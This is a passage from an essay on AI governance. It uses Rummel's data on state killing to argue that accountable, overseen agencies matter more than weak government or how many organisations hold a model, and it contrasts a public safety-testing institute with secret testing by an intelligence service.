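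Rummel's data don't support the case for weak government either. His sample contains no stateless societies, and many of the democracies at the low end of his ranking have powerful armies and efficient police. In all of these countries, courts, newspapers, opposition parties and voters can stop the people in charge. A country can therefore reduce the danger Rummel described without making its government weak.

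For AI, this means that which agency controls access, and who oversees it, matters more than how many organisations hold a model. Suppose two countries require the same safety test. In one, a technical institute runs the test, publishes the results, reports to the legislature and loses its powers after five years unless the legislature renews them. In the other, the intelligence service runs the test in secret and keeps a copy of every model. Both rules stop the same dangerous release, but the second also gives officials a new capability hidden from outsiders. Because democracies did most of their killing abroad and in colonies, where the victims had no vote, even the first country would need rules on what its army and spies may do to foreigners with the models it has tested.
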